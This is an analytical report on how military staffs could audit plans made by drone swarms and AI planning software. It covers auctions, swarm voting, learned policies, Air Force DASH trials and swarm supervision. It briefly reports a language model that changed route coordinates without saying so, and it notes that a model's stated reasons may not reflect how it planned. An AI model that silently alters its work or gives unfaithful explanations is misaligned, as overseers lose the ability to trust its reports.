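A program with all nine flight times could compare the six possible plans and pick the one with the lowest total. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, finds the assignment with the lowest total for larger teams without listing every possibility. It would choose the 17-minute plan both before and after the headwind. But every drone that runs it needs the whole table, or enough information about the other drones to reconstruct it. Auctions need less information, and for some bidding rules researchers have proved limits on how much worse the result can be than the best plan.

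Robots often bid for several tasks at once. In the widely used consensus-based bundle algorithm, each robot builds a list of tasks by repeatedly adding the one that looks best, then the robots compare bids to settle conflicts. In a version for robots that update at different times, a robot that loses one task also gives up every later task on its list, because it calculated those bids assuming it would be coming from the lost task. A single message can therefore undo most of a robot's route. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) proposes that robots bid for groups of neighbouring tasks instead, because the bundle algorithm treats each task as independent.

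Lost messages cause more trouble than poor bids. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) compared six task-allocation methods in 112,500 simulated missions, most of them with unreliable links. Four robots had to visit ten places on a grid. When a robot missed the message that another had already visited a place, it sometimes went there too. When links were unreliable and the goal was to keep total travel low, the robots averaged about 1.2 to 3.4 needless visits per mission, depending on the method.

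In a separate test, the robots had to agree on a complete plan before any of them moved. When half the messages were lost, the bundle auction reached a complete plan without conflicts in 35 of 100 attempts, and settled on a stable one in only nine. A method built on the Hungarian approach succeeded every time, but the test favored it because every robot began with the same full information and the method didn't have to send any messages. Once the robots were moving and learning of each other's progress over bad links, they made needless visits under this method too. These results come from simulated robots on an empty grid, not a military swarm, but the effect of lost messages should carry over.

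An auction leaves a fairly good record. In Lott and Honary's versions, each robot keeps a table of the winner and winning bid for every task, and the bundle version also records the time. After the first auction above, the table would show A with 4, C with 6 and B with 8. An officer could confirm that the rules produced this result, but couldn't tell that a better plan existed, because the table leaves out the bids that would reveal one. New entries also overwrite old ones unless the designers save the old ones, and two drones may hold different tables when messages are lost.

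### Votes

Auctions divide work among robots, but sometimes the whole swarm has to make one choice, such as which of two valleys to search first. Researchers call this the best-of-*n* problem. *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (2019) defines a swarm as having decided once a large majority of its robots hold the same opinion.

In the voter model, each robot now and then copies the opinion of a random neighbour. Under the majority rule, it adopts the majority opinion among its neighbours. The voter model is usually accurate but slow, while the majority rule is faster and makes more mistakes, according to *Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception* (2023).

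Copying at random would not favour the better valley by itself. Designers therefore have each robot broadcast its opinion for longer when it rates its option more highly. In a simplified version where every robot copies one message per round, let $x$ be the share of robots that favour valley A, and let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the ratings of the two valleys. On average, the share after the next round, $x'$, satisfies

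$$\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \frac{q_A}{q_B}\cdot\frac{x}{1-x}$$

If A is rated 0.6 and B 0.4, and the swarm starts evenly split, A's share grows to 60%, then 69%, then 77%. A modest difference in quality produces a large majority, even though no robot counts votes.

Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, studied how swarms decide when some of their information is bad. For example, a few robots may keep repeating one opinion whatever they hear, or an attacker may alter messages in transit. When robots directly copied each other's opinions, such interference often left the swarm deadlocked. A rule modelled on honeybees worked better across a wide range of conditions. Under this rule, a robot that hears an opinion conflicting with its own becomes undecided and stops broadcasting. Only undecided robots adopt a new opinion.

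The team checked its mathematical models and simulations with 24 experiments on 50 small physical robots, which had to choose between two colours of floor tile. The results closely matched the predicted trends. A tiled arena is much simpler than a valley with a jammer in it, but a military swarm could realistically face altered messages.

This kind of vote leaves a much thinner record than an auction. Each robot stores and communicates information about only one option, and its estimate of that option's quality can be extremely noisy. After the vote, an officer could find that 47 of 50 drones favour valley A, but the drones would hold no count of earlier opinions and no comparison of the valleys. If the designers had saved every message, the officer could trace how support for A spread. The explanation would still be statistical, because the drones that favoured A broadcast for longer after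 measuring, on average, a higher quality there.

### Rules that software breeds

Engineers can use a genetic algorithm to choose the numbers in a swarm's rules instead of setting them by hand. Schuety and Will (2018) did this in *The American Way of Swarm*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. A genetic algorithm tests many candidate rule sets, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to make new candidates.

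Schuety and Will's test was a base-defence game on a square map 7.6 miles across. They call it a wargame, although software played both sides. Fifty unarmed drones searched for ground forces approaching a base, and the game assumed that other friendly forces would deal with whatever the drones found. Every successful attack on the base added 1% damage.

The drones coordinated through a shared heat map, modelled on the scent trails of ants. A sighting heated the map around it and drew other drones in. Searching a square cooled it, so the others would look elsewhere for a while. On each turn, a drone moved towards the hottest nearby square or made a random move. Six numbers between 0 and 1 controlled the drones' behaviour, including how much heat a sighting added, how much a search cooled a square, and how far the drones could go from the base. With three decimal places each, they allow about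 a billion billion combinations.

The algorithm began with 100 rule sets for each side, spread across the whole range. Each set played every opposing set 20 times, for a total of 200,000 games. The ten best sets survived unchanged. Of the 90 new ones, 20 combined two successful parents, 30 were slightly altered copies, and 40 were random, to keep the search from settling too early. After that, the two sides took turns evolving against each other's best sets. Training took 30 generations, 780,000 games and two days.

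Schuety and Will then report that average damage to the base fell by 78 to 82%. These are percentage points. Damage fell from just over 120% to 41%, or by about two thirds. (It could exceed 100% because the game kept counting hits.)

That is a large improvement, but the starting point was weak. The 120% came from the initial rule sets, which nobody had designed to work well, and a single round of selection had already brought damage down to 70%. The thesis doesn't compare the bred rules with rules written by an experienced engineer. It also measured progress against one fixed group of attackers, so the rules may suit that opponent too closely. The game assumed that messages between drones always got through, even though the method is meant to help swarms that can't rely on their link to a controller.

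The learned policy is unusually readable for a product of machine learning because it consists of six numbers with known meanings. Schuety and Will preferred a genetic algorithm to a neural network partly because it is easier to explain. The final value for cooling was low, at 0.159, so drones soon returned to squares they had searched. Schuety and Will think this makes sense because one pass can miss something and the opponents keep moving. But the algorithm kept the low value only because it scored well, and they supplied this explanation afterwards. An officer would want to test the explanation, perhaps by checking whether the best value rises when the simulated cameras miss less.

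### Policies that robots learn together

Newer systems mostly use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several robots learn from a shared score. It is hard to work out how much each robot contributed to that score. If four drones find a missing boat after ten minutes, the score doesn't show whether the third drone's early turn helped.

A common answer is to train the robots with a central program that sees the whole team, then let them act without it. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one such method, QMIX, to teach the members of a swarm to keep communicating despite a jammer. Each robot $i$ learns an estimate $Q_i$ of how good each of its possible actions is. During training, a central "mixer" combines these into an estimate for the team, $Q_{tot}$, under one condition:

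$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0$$

A higher estimate for one robot can never lower the estimate for the team. So if each robot picks the action with its own highest estimate, together these actions also have the highest estimate for the team. The robots therefore no longer need the mixer once training ends. But the mixer also related each robot's choice to the team's result, so an investigator who wants that information has to obtain the mixer from the developers and run it again on recorded data.

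The robots in this design can also upload short summaries of their experience, which a server uses to improve the policy and send it back to them during deployment. The summaries are meant for training, but they could also help an auditor. The updates make auditing harder, because by the afternoon the robots may be using a different policy from the one staff checked that morning.

These methods now work in several tasks. *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026) describes simulated drones that spread out to cover an area using only local observations and messages from one another. The same policy worked for teams of different sizes without retraining, and its coverage was competitive with the theoretical upper limit. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), two small quadcopters carried a hanging load together in wind without exchanging messages,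 although a motion-capture system told them where the load and the other drone were. *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports flying a learned swarm policy outdoors with only onboard sensors and computers.

The *CrazyMARL* policy issues motor commands to each drone 250 times a second. Engineers can store every command, every sensor reading and the network that connected them, and replay any moment exactly. But this record is almost useless for explaining why the swarm acted as it did, because the network's numerical weights do not have individual meanings like those of Schuety and Will's six numbers. *Flying by Inference* (2026) lists interpretability as an open challenge for learned swarm policies, along with performance on missions unlike those in training.

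### Language models that write the plan

With a language model, an operator can order a search in a sentence. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) tested a system that splits such a mission between a large model on the ground and a small one for each drone. The operator might write that one of the houses could be on fire. The ground model then uses an older aerial map to mark up to 15 places worth checking, which the operator is shown. A conventional program divides the places among the drones to keep the longest route short. As the drones fly, the small model estimates the probability that each picture shows a fire. If the probability is high enough, the system sends the picture and its location back to the ground.

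In simulation, one to five drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. In five of the 11 failures, the ground model had marked no place near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the small model didn't report it. The operator would have had a median of 37 reported pictures to look through per mission. In forest fire missions, typically only a little over half of the pictures showed the fire.

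Before launch, the software automatically throws out sets of points that lie in a straight line at equal intervals, because the model has probably made them up. It doesn't check whether the remaining points cover the places where a fire could be. An operator might notice a gap on the map, but Sautenkov and colleagues didn't test this with people.

In an early version of the system, a language model wrote the code that divided the routes. One model changed the scale of the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route, so the finished system uses fixed code for this step. Staff who read only the plan's written description would have missed the error, because the description could have been sensible even though the drones flew somewhere else.

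Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, check much more. Their system directed 40 simulated robots through emergencies at a chemical plant. Its rules for the order of tasks use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One such rule might be

$$\Box(\text{casualty seen} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{rescue})$$

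The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", so the rule means that whenever a robot sees a casualty, a rescue must follow at some point. Software turns the rules into a map of every order in which the tasks may be done. A language model then breaks each task into steps, and an optimisation program assigns the steps to robots. The system completed 96% of its tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative.

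The guarantee covers only what the rules express. The rule above sets no deadline, so a rescue six hours later would satisfy it. The system relies on the optimisation program to save time. The planner also assumes that a robot can carry out any action on its list, such as fetching water, and that radio links are perfect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are optimistic. A plan that passes every formal check could therefore still fail NATO's test of feasibility.

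People also did much of the checking, so the high scores reflect the operator's work as well as the software's. When the researchers removed human verification, a score for plan quality, based on experts' answers, fell from 9.8 to 5.9. In one 11-minute simulation, the operator made 140 inputs, or about one every five seconds.

Other designers give the language model a smaller job. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), the model only turns speech into a structured order, and conventional algorithms do the planning. In *PEACE* (2026), the model writes a plan in a fixed format, and a separate service checks every movement command before the drone acts on it. In *As You Wish* (2026), a paper on farm robots, one model writes the plan and another separately writes the formal rule that the plan must satisfy. This should catch slips by either model,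 but both are versions of Anthropic's Claude, so they might misread an ambiguous order in the same way.

Small models can run on a drone, but *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested six models on four swarm missions and found that the smaller or faster ones struggled with long missions unless they had extra support. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a military trial in which a model with over 100 billion parameters delegated a mission to models about a tenth of its size running on a ground vehicle and drones.

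Language-model planners leave a more readable record than the other mechanisms do. Staff can save the original order, the marked map, the formal rules and the list of steps, and read most of them without an engineer's help. The model may also write out its reasons, but these may not match how it arrived at the plan.

### Plans by the swarm and plans for the swarm

Some of these mechanisms produce a plan before launch, and others produce one in flight. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose software that would plan before launch, following a military staff's usual planning steps. Their design is untested, and they note that secrecy makes it difficult to judge how advanced existing military systems are. The staff would still receive several courses of action, and could still put each through the five tests and a wargame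 before any drone took off.

A swarm that runs auctions or follows a learned policy doesn't give the staff a written plan. Its plan develops as the drones respond to wind, hills and one another, and may never exist in one place. The staff can examine the rules before the mission, watch and perhaps intervene during it, and examine the flight paths afterwards.

Many systems will do both. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, the plan for a gas fire required a metal mesh. A drone searched for two minutes without finding one, so the system switched to a plan that used water.

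This makes it important to settle what a commander has approved. Suppose a staff checks the 18-minute plan from the auction above, in which A searches area 1, and the commander signs it. The headwind then picks up and all three drones swap areas. The swarm has departed from its orders if the commander approved that particular assignment, but not if the commander approved three areas and an auction to divide them. In the second case, the swarm is following its orders using a plan that no officer has seen.

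## Can people keep up with the speed of swarms and planning software?

The three drones in the auction can swap areas within seconds. To judge whether the swap was sensible, an officer has to find the flight times and compare the totals, which takes at least a few minutes. Planning software makes the gap much wider. In one US Air Force experiment, a single company's software produced more options in an hour than one officer could have checked in two weeks of full-time work.

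Before a mission, a staff may have to choose from more plans than it can read, and once the mission starts, a swarm commander may have to watch more robots than a person can follow. Researchers have tested people in both situations, but none of the experiments below involved a staff auditing a plan that a swarm had made.

### How fast is planning software?

The Air Force has tested planning software in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each one, software developers work for about two weeks alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. None of these experiments involved a swarm, but similar software would probably draft plans for a swarm commander's staff and for both sides in the Air Force wargames that Losey described. If both sides plan with a tool that ignores cloud cover, neither is likely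 to exploit the other's mistake, and the game won't reveal it.

In DASH 2, held in July 2025, the software had to pick the best available weapon system for a given target. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the US Space Force on the team that runs the experiments, said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But the software's options weren't all viable, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. General Claude gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds that the errors were subtle, which makes them harder to catch and requires more expertise to correct them.

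The Air Force's own account is more positive. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies each used software to generate more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, and that the software was about as accurate as the people. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

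Published figures for the machines' speed advantage differ. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, as saying the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Taking eight seconds instead of 16 minutes is 120 times faster, and Breaking Defense calculated 400 times by comparing the time per option. The figures may describe different tools or different parts of the task, but none of these accounts explains how the Air Force measured the times.

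DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time the software had to propose whole sequences of actions that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

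The software's win is less decisive than it looks, because seven teams built tools and Henley gives the score of only the best one. The company behind that tool had also prepared unusually well. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said the company had standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its algorithm.

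The organisers deliberately put the people under stress and gave them problems from outside their normal training, with an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. A practised staff working on a familiar problem would presumably do much better than 48%. But staffs in a real war will also face unfamiliar problems under pressure, so the comparison still has some value.

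A more serious limit is that the simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. General Claude's example of what the DASH 2 software had missed was cloud, so the 97% is weak evidence of whether developers have fixed that kind of error. Henley also doesn't explain how the Air Force scored the options, including who judged them and whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

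Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

The Air Force has run more experiments in 2026, but its accounts of them contain much less data. In May, an experiment named MASH linked three kinds of tool in a chain. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the forces that could do it, and the third added the support they would need. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) quotes a captain who said the software let their team complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken before. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the data analysis was still under way but that early trends matched the previous experiments. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI,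 Space Force integration*, Henley reports that another DASH in July freed up operators' mental capacity, but gives no figures for speed or viability.

Viability figures would be especially useful for MASH because errors can build up along its chain of three tools. Suppose each tool gives a sound answer 90% of the time, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake spoils the plan. Then only about 73% of plans will be sound. But later tools might correct some earlier mistakes, and outsiders can't yet tell which effect is larger.

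### How long would it take to check the plans?

The 400-fold figure compares drafting speed. Three options in sixteen minutes is 320 seconds each, and ten in eight seconds is 0.8 seconds each, which is 400 times as fast. The figure does not include time to check the options, and a commander needs a plan that somebody has checked.

The table shows how long one officer would need to check every option for one problem at one option a minute, which is quick for a plan that has to pass NATO's five tests. The last row uses the larger DASH 2 batches, in which 6,000 solutions to 20 problems come to about 300 per problem, or 300 every three minutes.

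| | Drafting | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write 3 options, officer checks all 3 | 16 min | 3 min | 19 min |
| Software writes 10, officer checks all 10 | 8 s | 10 min | 10 min 8 s |
| Software writes 10, officer checks 3 | 8 s | 3 min | 3 min 8 s |
| Software writes 300, officer checks all 300 | 3 min | 5 h | 5 h 3 min |

If the officer checks all ten of the software's options, the whole process is less than twice as fast as when people wrote the plans. The speed advantage disappears if each check takes more than about two and a quarter minutes, although the staff would then have ten checked options instead of three. If the officer checks only three of the ten, the process is about six times faster, which is a large gain but far less than 400-fold.

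The table probably slightly overstates the software's advantage, because people check parts of a plan as they write it, and the officer may need longer to check an unfamiliar plan with no author to ask.

The largest batches contain far more options than any staff could review. Checking the options that one company's software produced in an hour would take 100 hours at one minute each.

A staff could check a sample instead. As an illustration, suppose that 3% of the 300 options for one problem are bad, which matches the failure rate of the best DASH 3 tool. That makes nine bad options. An officer who picks 20 options at random will miss all nine with probability

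$$\frac{\binom{291}{20}}{\binom{300}{20}} \approx 0.53$$

The top of the fraction is the number of ways to pick 20 options from the 291 good ones, and the bottom is the number of ways to pick 20 from all 300. Even an officer who never makes a mistake has a 53% chance of seeing only good options. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad option, the officer would have to check 84. Those 84 would include, on average, only two or three of the nine bad options.

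The 48% figure from DASH 3 also casts doubt on human checking, because the people who would check the software's plans are the same sort of people whose own plans failed about half the time. They may be much better at checking plans than at writing them, since spotting a flaw is often easier than writing a sound plan. But the Air Force's accounts don't report how many of the software's errors the operators caught.

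### What if software sorts the options?

Ohlund wants computers to go through the possibilities so that staff can present "the highest quality menu of decisions" to the right commander. The DASH 2 software already ranked its recommendations according to the commander's intent, and often gave reasons for the ranking. At one minute per plan, an officer could read the top five in five minutes instead of spending five hours on all 300.

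This is a good answer to the problem of volume. Software can also apply the same check to every plan, which people can't do at this scale. A change like the one in DASH 2, which would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, would remove at least 1,200 invalid options from a batch of 6,000. It makes sense for staff to spend some of their time finding such faults in the software instead of spending all of it reading individual plans.

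Ranking can push bad plans to the top. Suppose software has drafted 300 ways to search a coast for a missing boat, and ranks them by how soon the drones would finish. Nine of the plans send drones through a fog bank, where their cameras can't detect a boat. The software has no data on fog, so these nine look faster than plans that happen to go around it, and six of them land in the top ten. Bad plans make up 3% of the batch but 60% of the ten plans that the staff reads. The same can happen with any mistake that improves a plan's score.

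The staff also doesn't see which plans the software rejected. If the software discards every search that lasts more than four hours, it might discard the only plan that covers a distant inlet. Much of the decision now depends on the ranking criteria, their weights and the data behind them, and an officer can't work these out by reading the top five plans. Staff could ask for the criteria and also read a few rejected plans. This would take only a few more minutes, but such a small sample could easily miss a rare mistake.

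Fast drafting could also give people more time to check the software's work. If software does in one minute what used to take 19, a staff with a 20-minute deadline has 19 minutes left for review. But commanders may prefer to spend that time on other things. The captain at MASH described using the saved time for more tasks, which left about ten minutes for each instead of nearly an hour. In a crisis, commanders might use it to act sooner, which could add to the risk of escalation suggested by RAND's wargame.

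### How many robots can one person handle?

Once a swarm is flying, the commander's attention becomes the main limit. Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots a person can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) explains that fan-out depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot.

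$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Suppose a search drone can work alone for 270 seconds, and the commander needs 30 seconds to assign it a new area. While it works, the commander can assign areas to nine other drones, so the fan-out is ten.

The formula works best when drones need attention one after another. If three need it at once, the third has to wait a minute. The answer also varies greatly with the task. *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017) describes early experiments in which people assigned goals to simulated robots in a search. Returns diminished beyond about eight robots, but the researchers expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

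A commander can handle many more robots by giving orders to groups. If one 30-second order can send ten drones to search an area, and the group can then work alone for 270 seconds, the same commander can handle ten groups, or a hundred drones. *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* studies robots that all receive the same command, and finds some tasks in which the benefit of adding robots never plateaus.

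Grouping helps only if the robots coordinate themselves. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing the corners of a box. If a person has to keep the box straight, they must switch back and forth between the robots, and their effort can grow faster than the number of robots.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The strongest evidence that one person can supervise a large swarm comes from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. In its final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, two teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into a mock town. The robots searched for coded markers that stood for information, civilians and threats, and some of the simulated threats could disable a robot.

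*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) is a study of one team's two swarm commanders. On the main days of data collection, each shift used between 81 and 93 real vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones. The commander on duty stood in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual reality headset that showed them on a three-dimensional model of the town.

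The team prepared a mission plan beforehand and could refine it in simulation. The commander loaded the plan, started its phases and gave further orders, such as to survey a particular building, as the robots reported what they found. The commander could name the vehicles for the job or let a central program choose suitable ones nearby. The vehicles then planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries could hand over to others automatically.

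Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. An algorithm used these data to estimate workload every five seconds, and Adams and colleagues counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. They classified 377 of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, which is 3.1%, though they report 3.2%. They report that the commanders completed their missions, and conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 varied robots in the real world.

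Overload was much more common at some times than at others. On 16 November, while distinguished visitors watched, the commander was overloaded in 16% of the estimates from the first 35 minutes. The longest unbroken spell, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the team was restarting the system with just 30 simulated vehicles during persistent network failures. Technical faults contributed more to that spell than the number of robots did.

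After the exercise, one commander described feeling "red lined" when they had to keep writing detailed orders because they couldn't trust the software to choose the vehicles. In one shift, the software would assign both real and simulated drones, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real ones. The commander found supervising manageable when they could let the software choose vehicles, but exhausting when they had to choose each one themselves.

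These results show what experts can do with a lot of support. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. The commander was the only person operating the swarm, but a team member told them which plan and orders to issue. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the central program.

The workload estimates are also uncertain. The researchers couldn't fit their eye tracker under the headset, so they used average visual workload values from a model of a different task. This is a significant gap, because watching a swarm is mostly visual. They also found that stress seemed to inflate the estimates of physical workload, which may have made some periods look busier than they were.

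The other team, led by Northrop Grumman, also had a single user control a swarm of 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots at the exercise, according to Taranta and colleagues. This supports the view that a well-designed interface lets one person give orders to well over a hundred robots. It doesn't show how well the user understood what the 174 robots were doing.

### When the swarm changes size

The number of robots a commander has to watch may change during a mission, as some fail and others join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested how such changes affect mental workload in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026). They recruited 34 participants online, 16 for one study and 18 for another. Each participant watched a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. In every clip one drone disappeared, and the participant had to say which of four colours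 it was, then rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

In the first study, the swarm had 4 to 20 drones, and its size changed by at most two from one clip to the next. In the second, it had 8 to 24 drones, and its size could change by up to 16. Hunt and colleagues compared each result with results from clips in which the swarm was the same size but had not just changed.

Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy but did affect how hard the task felt. After the swarm grew by two or four drones, participants generally reported the same workload as in the comparison clips, or less. After it shrank by that much, they tended to report the same or more. Hunt and colleagues suggest that people adjust to a swarm as it slowly grows, and that some of the strain of watching a larger swarm remains after it shrinks.

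Larger changes had a different effect. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones and rose when it shrank by eight. The pattern seemed to continue for changes of 12. But the differences in reported workload faded and then disappeared.

After a big jump in numbers, people did worse without feeling they were working harder. The study was small and its participants were members of the public watching short clips, so this is only a tentative warning about relying on workload. But if the result also holds for swarm commanders, a commander who feels comfortable could be missing things, and the low rate of overload at Fort Campbell is less reassuring than it looks. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring in practice. The person would then spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, which the study didn't test.

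### When a correction makes things worse

Fan-out is based on the idea that a robot performs worse when left alone for too long. With a swarm, a commander can also intervene too early. The robots need time to adjust to one another after an instruction, and a second instruction during that time can leave the swarm worse off than if the commander had done nothing. Researchers call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while "neglect benevolence".

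Suppose a swarm is flying north and the commander orders a 90-degree turn to the east. A few drones turn at once, and the others follow as they align with their neighbours. In a simple model, the swarm's average heading after $t$ minutes, in degrees east of north, is

$$h(t) = 90\,(1 - e^{-t})$$

After one minute, the swarm has turned 57 of the 90 degrees ordered. A commander who thinks it has stopped short might order a further 33 degrees. The swarm would then settle on a heading of 123 degrees, well past the target. If the commander had waited, the swarm would have reached 78 degrees after two minutes and 86 after three, and needed no correction.

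*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, describes an algorithm that finds the best moment to intervene. This requires a complicated calculation of how long the swarm would take to settle if the instruction came at each of several times. The survey suggests a rougher estimate based on the time since the last instruction, how accurately the swarm is holding its direction and how well it is keeping together.

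Commanders under pressure may find it hard to wait. When the swarm at Fort Campbell launched, many vehicles typically blocked one another, and the commander usually gave them time to sort this out. On the day of the visit, the commander stepped in earlier to get the swarm moving, and the commander's estimated workload spiked. Later orders to larger numbers of vehicles caused more blockages. Waiting would probably have reduced the commander's workload, but it isn't clear whether the swarm would have done better.

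The commander's window for action runs from the end of the swarm's settling time to the end of its neglect time. If a swarm needs three minutes to settle and its performance suffers after four and a half, the commander has 90 seconds to judge the result and respond. Until the swarm settles, one that is still turning can look just like one that has received the wrong order. But in an emergency, such as drones heading for an airport, the commander should stop them at once instead of waiting.

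The way a person intervenes matters too. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) compared direct control of a swarm with help from a robot, in an experiment inspired by shepherding. Under direct control, users had to plan paths and constantly adjust how hard they pushed the swarm. Their performance varied significantly with the swarm's cohesion, and swarms with low cohesion split into smaller groups. The paper recommends controls based on the swarm's overall shape, centre and heading, with finer control available when it splits.

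### Supervising a swarm is not the same as auditing its plan

The commanders at Fort Campbell could see each vehicle's battery level, current task and planned route, and whether its data were up to date. A person needs this kind of information to supervise a swarm, because it shows whether the robots are following their orders. Auditors have to judge whether the orders themselves were sound. For example, a hundred drones could be searching the wrong valley even if their commander prevented every collision and had every battery changed on time.

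Auditing also takes time that the usual measures of supervision leave out. In the fan-out example, the commander spent 30 seconds giving each drone a new area. If they spend another minute finding out why each drone went where it did, the interaction time rises to 90 seconds and the fan-out falls from ten to four. The commander could audit one order to a group in less time than ten separate orders, but that audit would not cover how the drones divided the work.

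Staff can check a plan made before launch while no drones need supervision. When drones swap tasks in flight, as they did in the auction, any check takes time the commander also needs for supervising them.

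## Why is a swarm's course of action hard for a staff to audit?

An officer auditing a swarm's plan faces six problems. The reasons for the plan are spread across many robots, and no robot's rules describe what the group will do. The robots' states combine in more ways than anyone could check one by one. The officer will struggle to work out which robots made a difference. A learned policy comes without an explanation of its choices, and the plan may change after the commander has approved it.

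More time and computing power would solve only some of these problems. With unlimited amounts of both, a staff could check every combination of states in a finite model of one swarm and calculate how much each robot contributed. But it couldn't recover a message that nobody saved or find a reason that was never in the program, and the plan could still change while the staff was checking it.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, simulated robots and the opinions of engineers. None of the studies below observed a military staff auditing a swarm's plan.

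### What experts ask when a swarm goes wrong

Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) outlined the problem in an early study, *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*. They sent an online questionnaire to two research mailing lists and analysed answers from 26 people with at least a year's experience of swarm robotics. Just under half were researchers, and most of the rest were doctoral students or worked in industry.

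The experts read two scenarios about a drone swarm looking for survivors after a hurricane. In one, the swarm suddenly stopped on its way to the search area, and in the other, it failed to find all the casualties. The experts suggested explanations and listed the questions they would ask to find the fault. Naiseh and colleagues sorted the answers into six categories and counted how often each came up.

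| Category | Explanations | Questions | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | How many of the robots agree? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Why this route and not another? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurate is the information the robots exchange? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What can't the sensors detect? |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why does this group of robots have this task? |
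| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the size of the swarm? |

Consensus ranked first in both columns. The experts wanted to know how many robots supported a decision, which ones they were, and how opinion in the swarm might shift. An officer would probably ask the same questions but should treat the answers with caution, because if robots adopt opinions from one another, 47 out of 50 may agree on the basis of only a few measurements.

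The experts also explained the same event differently. One thought the swarm had stopped to charge its batteries, another that it was avoiding obstacles, and a third that the faster drones were waiting for the slower ones. The scenario was invented, so none was the right answer. But all three fit what an observer would see, so an officer with only the flight paths couldn't choose between them.

The experts named three main difficulties in explaining swarms. Explanations take computing power and can distract an operator in an emergency. They become more complex as the swarm grows, and much of the extra information is irrelevant to the person reading it. They may also be unsound because the information behind them is missing or out of date.

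The survey is a good list of things to investigate but weak evidence about what a staff needs, because the experts build or study swarms and were looking for faults after a failure. An officer deciding whether to approve a plan might care less about hardware and more about what the plan puts at risk. Naiseh and colleagues also say that their analysis is incomplete.

### Reasons scattered over many robots

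Suppose drone 4 turns away from a valley because drone 9 reported that the valley had already been searched. Drone 9 was relaying a message from drone 12, which later crashed into a lake. To find out whether the turn made sense, an officer needs the data stored on all three drones, so someone would have to recover drone 12 from the lake.

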